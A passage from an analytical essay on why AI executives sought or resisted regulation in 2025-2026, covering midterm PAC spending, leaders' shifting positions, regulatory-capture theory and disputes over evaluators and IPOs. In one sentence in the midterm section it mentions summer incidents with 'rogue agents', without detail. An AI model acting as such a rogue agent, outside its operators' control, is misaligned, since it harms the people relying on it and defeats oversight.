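| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

White puts the South Carolina figure at $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the money against her and called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The evidence for that is thin. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. White's often-quoted finding is that the industries' side lost nine of twelve competitive races. That count combines AI with cryptocurrency, and more than $64 million of the $74.7 million on the losing side went into one Ohio race about crypto.

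Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives more weight to anger about data centres, a separate issue from frontier AI safety. Fortune cites a March poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but also a survey that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, so voters may dislike AI without choosing a senator because of it.

The better evidence that Leading the Future was in trouble came from its own donors. It reported no new donations in the three months to September. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff, and that a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving at all. The network even spent $200,000 to support a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin argue that the summer's incidents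 with rogue agents had made it politically untenable to override state laws without a federal replacement.

### How four leaders' positions changed

**Zuckerberg** has changed his position on regulation the least. In 2017 he called warnings of catastrophe irresponsible, and in August 2024 he still objected to regulating the "theoretical harms" of open-source AI in advance. Meta was fighting SB 1047 that month. In 2025 it refused to sign the European code and set up its own political committees to support AI-friendly state candidates. These actions are consistent with his earlier statements, since he had never asked for rules against extinction.

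Zuckerberg has come to take the danger more seriously. In its safety framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. By July he was also warning about the safety of superintelligence. In September 2026 he signed the White House accord, which is voluntary. He has therefore accepted precautions for his own company without supporting a law that would enforce them on everyone.

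**Musk** has consistently supported regulation. He asked the governors for a regulator in 2017, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and backed SB 1047 in 2024. His conduct as a developer is harder to reconcile with that support. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that he would still pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a good version himself. His strategy changed while his opinion stayed the same, and the change follows from his 2017 claim that no company can slow down alone.

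However, companies could take some precautions regardless of what their rivals did. In May 2025 xAI missed its deadline for publishing a final safety framework, which it had promised at the Seoul summit a year earlier. Two months later it released its model Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish. By contrast, when xAI signed only part of the European code, it was objecting to particular terms, since it accepted the section on catastrophic risk.

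On 12 September 2026 Musk, who by then ran an AI team himself, endorsed Amodei's call to slow AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. He had talked to the governors about slowing all the teams at once nine years earlier.

**Amodei** was a researcher at OpenAI in 2017, so his record as a company head begins later. He asked the Senate for mandatory tests in 2023, sought to weaken California's SB 1047 in 2024, endorsed a disclosure law in 2025 and asked for a power to block training in 2026. His requests became milder and then much stronger. His stated reason is that the form of the risks became clear only after 2024. This explains the later shift better than the earlier one, because the risks were no clearer when he testified to the Senate than when Anthropic objected to SB 1047 a year later.

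Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to some of SB 1047's terms and viewed the bill more favorably after lawmakers changed them. Anthropic reversed one of its own commitments in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful companies carried on. Musk made the same argument in 2017. It is a reason to want a law, and Anthropic was also paying a political group to promote one.

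**Altman** reversed his position most clearly. In May 2023 he asked for a licensing agency. A year later he said he was very nervous about regulatory overreach, though he still favoured international oversight of the most powerful systems. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the chair of the commerce committee, asked about a European-style system in which companies need the government's approval in advance, and Altman said that would be "disastrous". He wanted a light national framework and thought the industry should work out standards first, citing the need to move fast enough to stay ahead of China.

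Altman's answer can be defended as an objection to one kind of licensing. Cruz's question suggested a heavy system covering much of the industry, which the European Act does not impose on general-purpose models, while Altman's 2023 proposal would have exempted nearly everyone but the largest developers. But he did not argue for that narrower licence at the hearing. He had also told senators in 2023 that the United States could lead the world in regulation, so he now weighed competition with China quite differently.

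Altman moved back toward his earlier position in 2026. OpenAI's summer framework called for outside tests of frontier models, and in September he agreed with Amodei that development should slow. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, notes that both men accepted embedded evaluators, but asks why this should depend on a company's consent. Carson runs an advocacy group for AI regulation and helped to found Public First, so he is not neutral. But Altman's record supports his point, because Altman's position has changed with his view of the competition and may change again.

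Stan reports that Altman also distanced himself from the political fight in October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The president of his company had been one of the largest donors.

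## Did the calls serve the companies' own interests?

Critics suspect that company heads who ask for regulation are trying to keep smaller competitors out, advertise their products by calling them dangerous, and draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Outsiders can partly test these suspicions by looking at which rules the companies seek and what they give up.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

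The idea that companies use regulation against their competitors owes most to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can profit from the government's power to coerce, which companies lack, by obtaining subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes for its products, or having the government fix prices.

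Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control who may enter it. Firms often prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Voters tolerate such rules because each voter loses too little to study the question, while the firms have a lot to gain.

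In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese argue that Stigler overstated his case. The US government deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article, and industries have often fought costly rules and lost. Some of his evidence also has another possible explanation. Stigler attributed stricter limits on trucks in states with shorter train journeys to the railways' influence, but those states may have had denser populations, so that heavy trucks endangered more people.

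The licensing that Altman requested in 2023 is the kind of rule Stigler expected established firms to seek. But companies in the two-firm game also need a rule that binds everyone, even if they only want to be careful. A request for regulation fits both explanations, so the details of the proposed rules are more informative than the request itself.

### Who would bear the cost

Many costs of regulation are fixed. A developer has to hire an auditor and write reports whether it has ten customers or ten million. Suppose this costs each firm $5 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue.

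| Annual revenue | If the rule covers every firm | If it covers only firms above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A rule that applied to every firm would probably ruin the smallest and barely affect the largest. With the revenue threshold, the smallest firm pays nothing and no firm pays more than 1% of its revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold for most of its duties, and the 2023 licensing proposals targeted only the most capable models. A high compute threshold has a similar effect, because only a rich company can afford to train a model above it.

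Such exemptions fit a less famous observation in Stigler's paper, that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the fixed-cost argument against Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen report that he called the plan "regulatory capture". Big laboratories could absorb the costs, he wrote, but the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building. However, the plan is aimed at companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most of those models. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if lawmakers lowered the threshold, which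 they might want to do because small models that anyone can download and alter carry their own risks.

Even with a threshold, large firms keep some advantages. If a firm with just over $500 million in revenue has a 5% profit margin, compliance takes a fifth of its profit. The same cost would take 1% of the profit of a $10 billion firm, also at a 5% margin. A growing firm might therefore stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger rival. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. For example, a large customer could demand from a small supplier the same safety reports that the law requires only of large ones.

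A company may gain more from influencing what the rules require than from any saving on fixed costs. If a law requires what one company already does, that company pays nothing extra, while its competitors have to catch up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know little about AI turn for advice to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests.

A rule that favours large firms can still do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory to allow for such rules. One example is the requirement to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which few people would abolish even though big companies can afford it far more easily than small ones.

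### What the industry lobbies for

Most of the evidence suggests that the leading companies are not lobbying for strict rules, as they should be if they mainly wanted to shut out competitors. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were academics or worked for think tanks and advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer and another was a former staffer. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

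Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and two were doubtful. One said that AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

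Wei and colleagues counted the interviews in which experts named each channel of influence as important. The most common were:

- setting the agenda, by steering which problems and solutions officials discuss (15 of 17)
- direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13)
- influence on academic research (10)
- control of information, for instance by withholding details of how a company trained its model (9)
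- the status that officials grant to technical experts (7)
- influence on the media (7)

Some interviewees saw companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments of 2023 as agenda-setting, because lawmakers may use them as the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want its existing practices to become rules so that it saves money while its competitors have to match it.

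The sample is small and was partly recruited through referrals, and it is evidence of what experts believed rather than what companies did. One of the arguments is also weaker now, because the leading AI companies have plenty of customers and therefore a market position to protect.

More recent work also suggests that the industry mostly resists rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but accepts that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that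 shut out competitors.

These findings concern the industry as a whole, so a particular company may still have acted in its own interest. But OpenAI also sought lighter duties in Europe and opposed SB 1047 in California, which a company would not do if it wanted strict law as a barrier against competitors. Its record better fits Wei and colleagues' observation that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

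They also question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, since the companies and investors making them may gain from weaker rules. Andreessen and Sacks, for example, are both technology investors.

### Danger as advertising

A company head who warns that AI could end civilisation also implies that the company is building something very powerful, and investors may conclude that it will be worth a fortune. The blogger Rod Trent made this charge against Anthropic in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), published three days after Amodei's September essay. He wrote that "existential risk" already served as the company's marketing department.

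The suspicion that the calls were self-interested would be stronger if companies gave the warnings mainly while raising money, if their leaders privately dismissed them, or if the warnings contained nothing that outsiders could check. It would be weaker if people with nothing to sell gave the same warnings, if the warnings predated the product, or if the speakers lost something by giving them.

The timing slightly supports Trent, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. But the attack on Hugging Face that July gave him another reason to publish it. Musk and Altman had also warned about AI before OpenAI existed, and Amodei had worked on its risks before founding Anthropic. Hinton left Google in 2023 before giving his warnings, and Bengio is an academic.

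Employees' views also make it unlikely that the warnings are purely advertising. According to VandeHei and Allen, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Trent himself reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Trent treats the resignation and these statements as part of the company's pattern, but a researcher is unlikely to resign publicly to promote a product. This is weaker evidence about the company heads, who could be more cynical than their staff.

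Some claims about dangerous abilities can be checked. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Outside experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. The disclosure advertised the models, but it also gave specialists a specific attack to examine, which a forecast of extinction does not.

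A reputation for caution has commercial value, and Amodei openly uses it. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Anthropic would benefit from its reputation for caution whether or not the danger was real.

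### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the best-known version of the distraction argument in their reply to the pause letter in March 2023. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected that such talk obscures responsibility, because people who see the machine as the danger may forget to hold its builders accountable.

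A company could profit if talk of existential risk distracted lawmakers from data and working conditions. A law on either would cost it money at once, while a law about hypothetical future models costs it nothing today. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits,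 and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

In the three experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

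One result did suggest that the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect narrowly missed the usual 5% standard of significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

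The experiments measured opinions after participants had read five headlines, not after years of news coverage. They are also limited evidence about legislators. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings and few staff who understand AI, so time spent on extinction leaves less for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

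Legislators' actions give the distraction argument limited support. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate hearings at which Altman and Amodei testified in 2023, and the same series included a hearing on election deepfakes. Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The EU's AI Act regulates hiring software as well as the most capable models. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

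Lawmakers might still have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies steer officials towards text and image generation and away from policing, military use and surveillance. This is also a kind of distraction, but it does not depend on fear of extinction.

### Sacks's challenge and Karpf's objection

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Altman and Musk agreed, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he objected to their accompanying requests for relief from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product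 liability.

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less so that all of them earn more. Sacks's concern is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could spare AI companies much of the huge cost of racing each other, whether or not it made anyone safer. But this is mainly an argument against letting the companies set the limits themselves. If a public agency set the limits, the companies would be less able to design a slowdown for their own profit. Sacks, however, also opposes an approval regime.

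He was also asking for something difficult, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and if the two companies agree to slow down together, they may break the antitrust laws that Sacks does not want to suspend. Product liability, his alternative, would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Governments can combine liability with rules set in advance, as Amodei's November outline would. In the European Union, strict product liability will cover standalone software from 9 December, alongside the duties in the AI Act.

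Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, criticised Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wanted the government to be tougher and did not trust the industry to police itself. He believed that Amodei was sincere but put commercial ambition first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." He argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because they would make other companies adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already used and could revise whenever they got in its way.

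Karpf asked who would pay the embedded evaluators. If Anthropic's funders pay them, he argued, they depend on the people with the most to lose from a bad report. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level positions at around $400,000. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. He thought supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

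This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators and to the White House accord that followed twelve days later, under which each company hires its own auditor. It is less fair to Amodei's overall position. Anthropic's June framework already required financially independent evaluators, as The Decoder reported, and his November outline would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

A law alone would not solve the problem of pay, because banks hire supervisors away from the government too. It would help if developers paid a levy to a public agency, which then chose and paid the evaluators. Fees from national banks already fund the US agency that supervises them.

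### What the companies gave up

A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, as long as a company that did not believe its own warnings would have been unlikely to make it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, though outsiders cannot easily check how much. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure about the model's safety. The delay was probably expensive, because Claude came out in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT, which was already famous by then. The six-week postponement of training in late 2026 was shorter, but Anthropic's competitors were also closer behind.

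Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. This costs little money, but outsiders may now discover things the company would prefer to keep private. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic could not end the arrangement. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that Anthropic can revoke any authority the evaluator METR has over it.

OpenAI's postponed share offering is weaker evidence than it first appears. On 11 September Altman said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, "given everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a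 private company". This makes sense, because investors in a listed company can punish delays by selling their shares.

But Ma adds that the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting until 2027. A top consideration then was the share offering of Musk's SpaceX, whose price had jumped and then quickly tumbled. *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's was the only technology offering left on the autumn calendar. Under these market conditions, even a company that cared nothing about safety might well have waited.

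Berkowitz and Phifer thought OpenAI's decision put Amodei under pressure to do the same, but he did not. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, reported on 17 November that Anthropic still planned to go public two days later. This supports Karpf's criticism to some extent. Anthropic could reply that it needs money to stay at the frontier, where its example has the most influence on other companies. But this reasoning can justify almost any commercial decision, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for taking investors in 2019.

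### Motive and merit

Knowing why a company head proposed a rule would not settle whether the rule was good. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming that private interests and the public interest conflict, when a rule can serve both. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, for example, served both the aviation industry and its passengers. Sincere people can also propose bad rules, so even if those who called for a six-month pause in 2023 were sincere, six months might not have achieved anything.

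To judge a rule, lawmakers need to know what it would prevent, what it would cost and who would enforce it. They can work out much of this without knowing what Amodei or Altman privately wants. A threshold that is too low will burden small firms, and an independent audit may catch a dangerous model, whatever the motives of the people who proposed them.

Motive matters more when lawmakers have to take somebody's word, as the governors did when Musk said he had seen the most advanced AI. Outsiders still cannot examine most unreleased models, so they have reason to be wary of claims from anyone who profits from a particular answer. Amodei might exaggerate the danger, and Huang, whose company sells the chips, might play it down. Independent evaluators with enough access could help outsiders rely less on the companies' word, but Sacks and Karpf, who agree on little else, both doubted that METR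 was independent enough.
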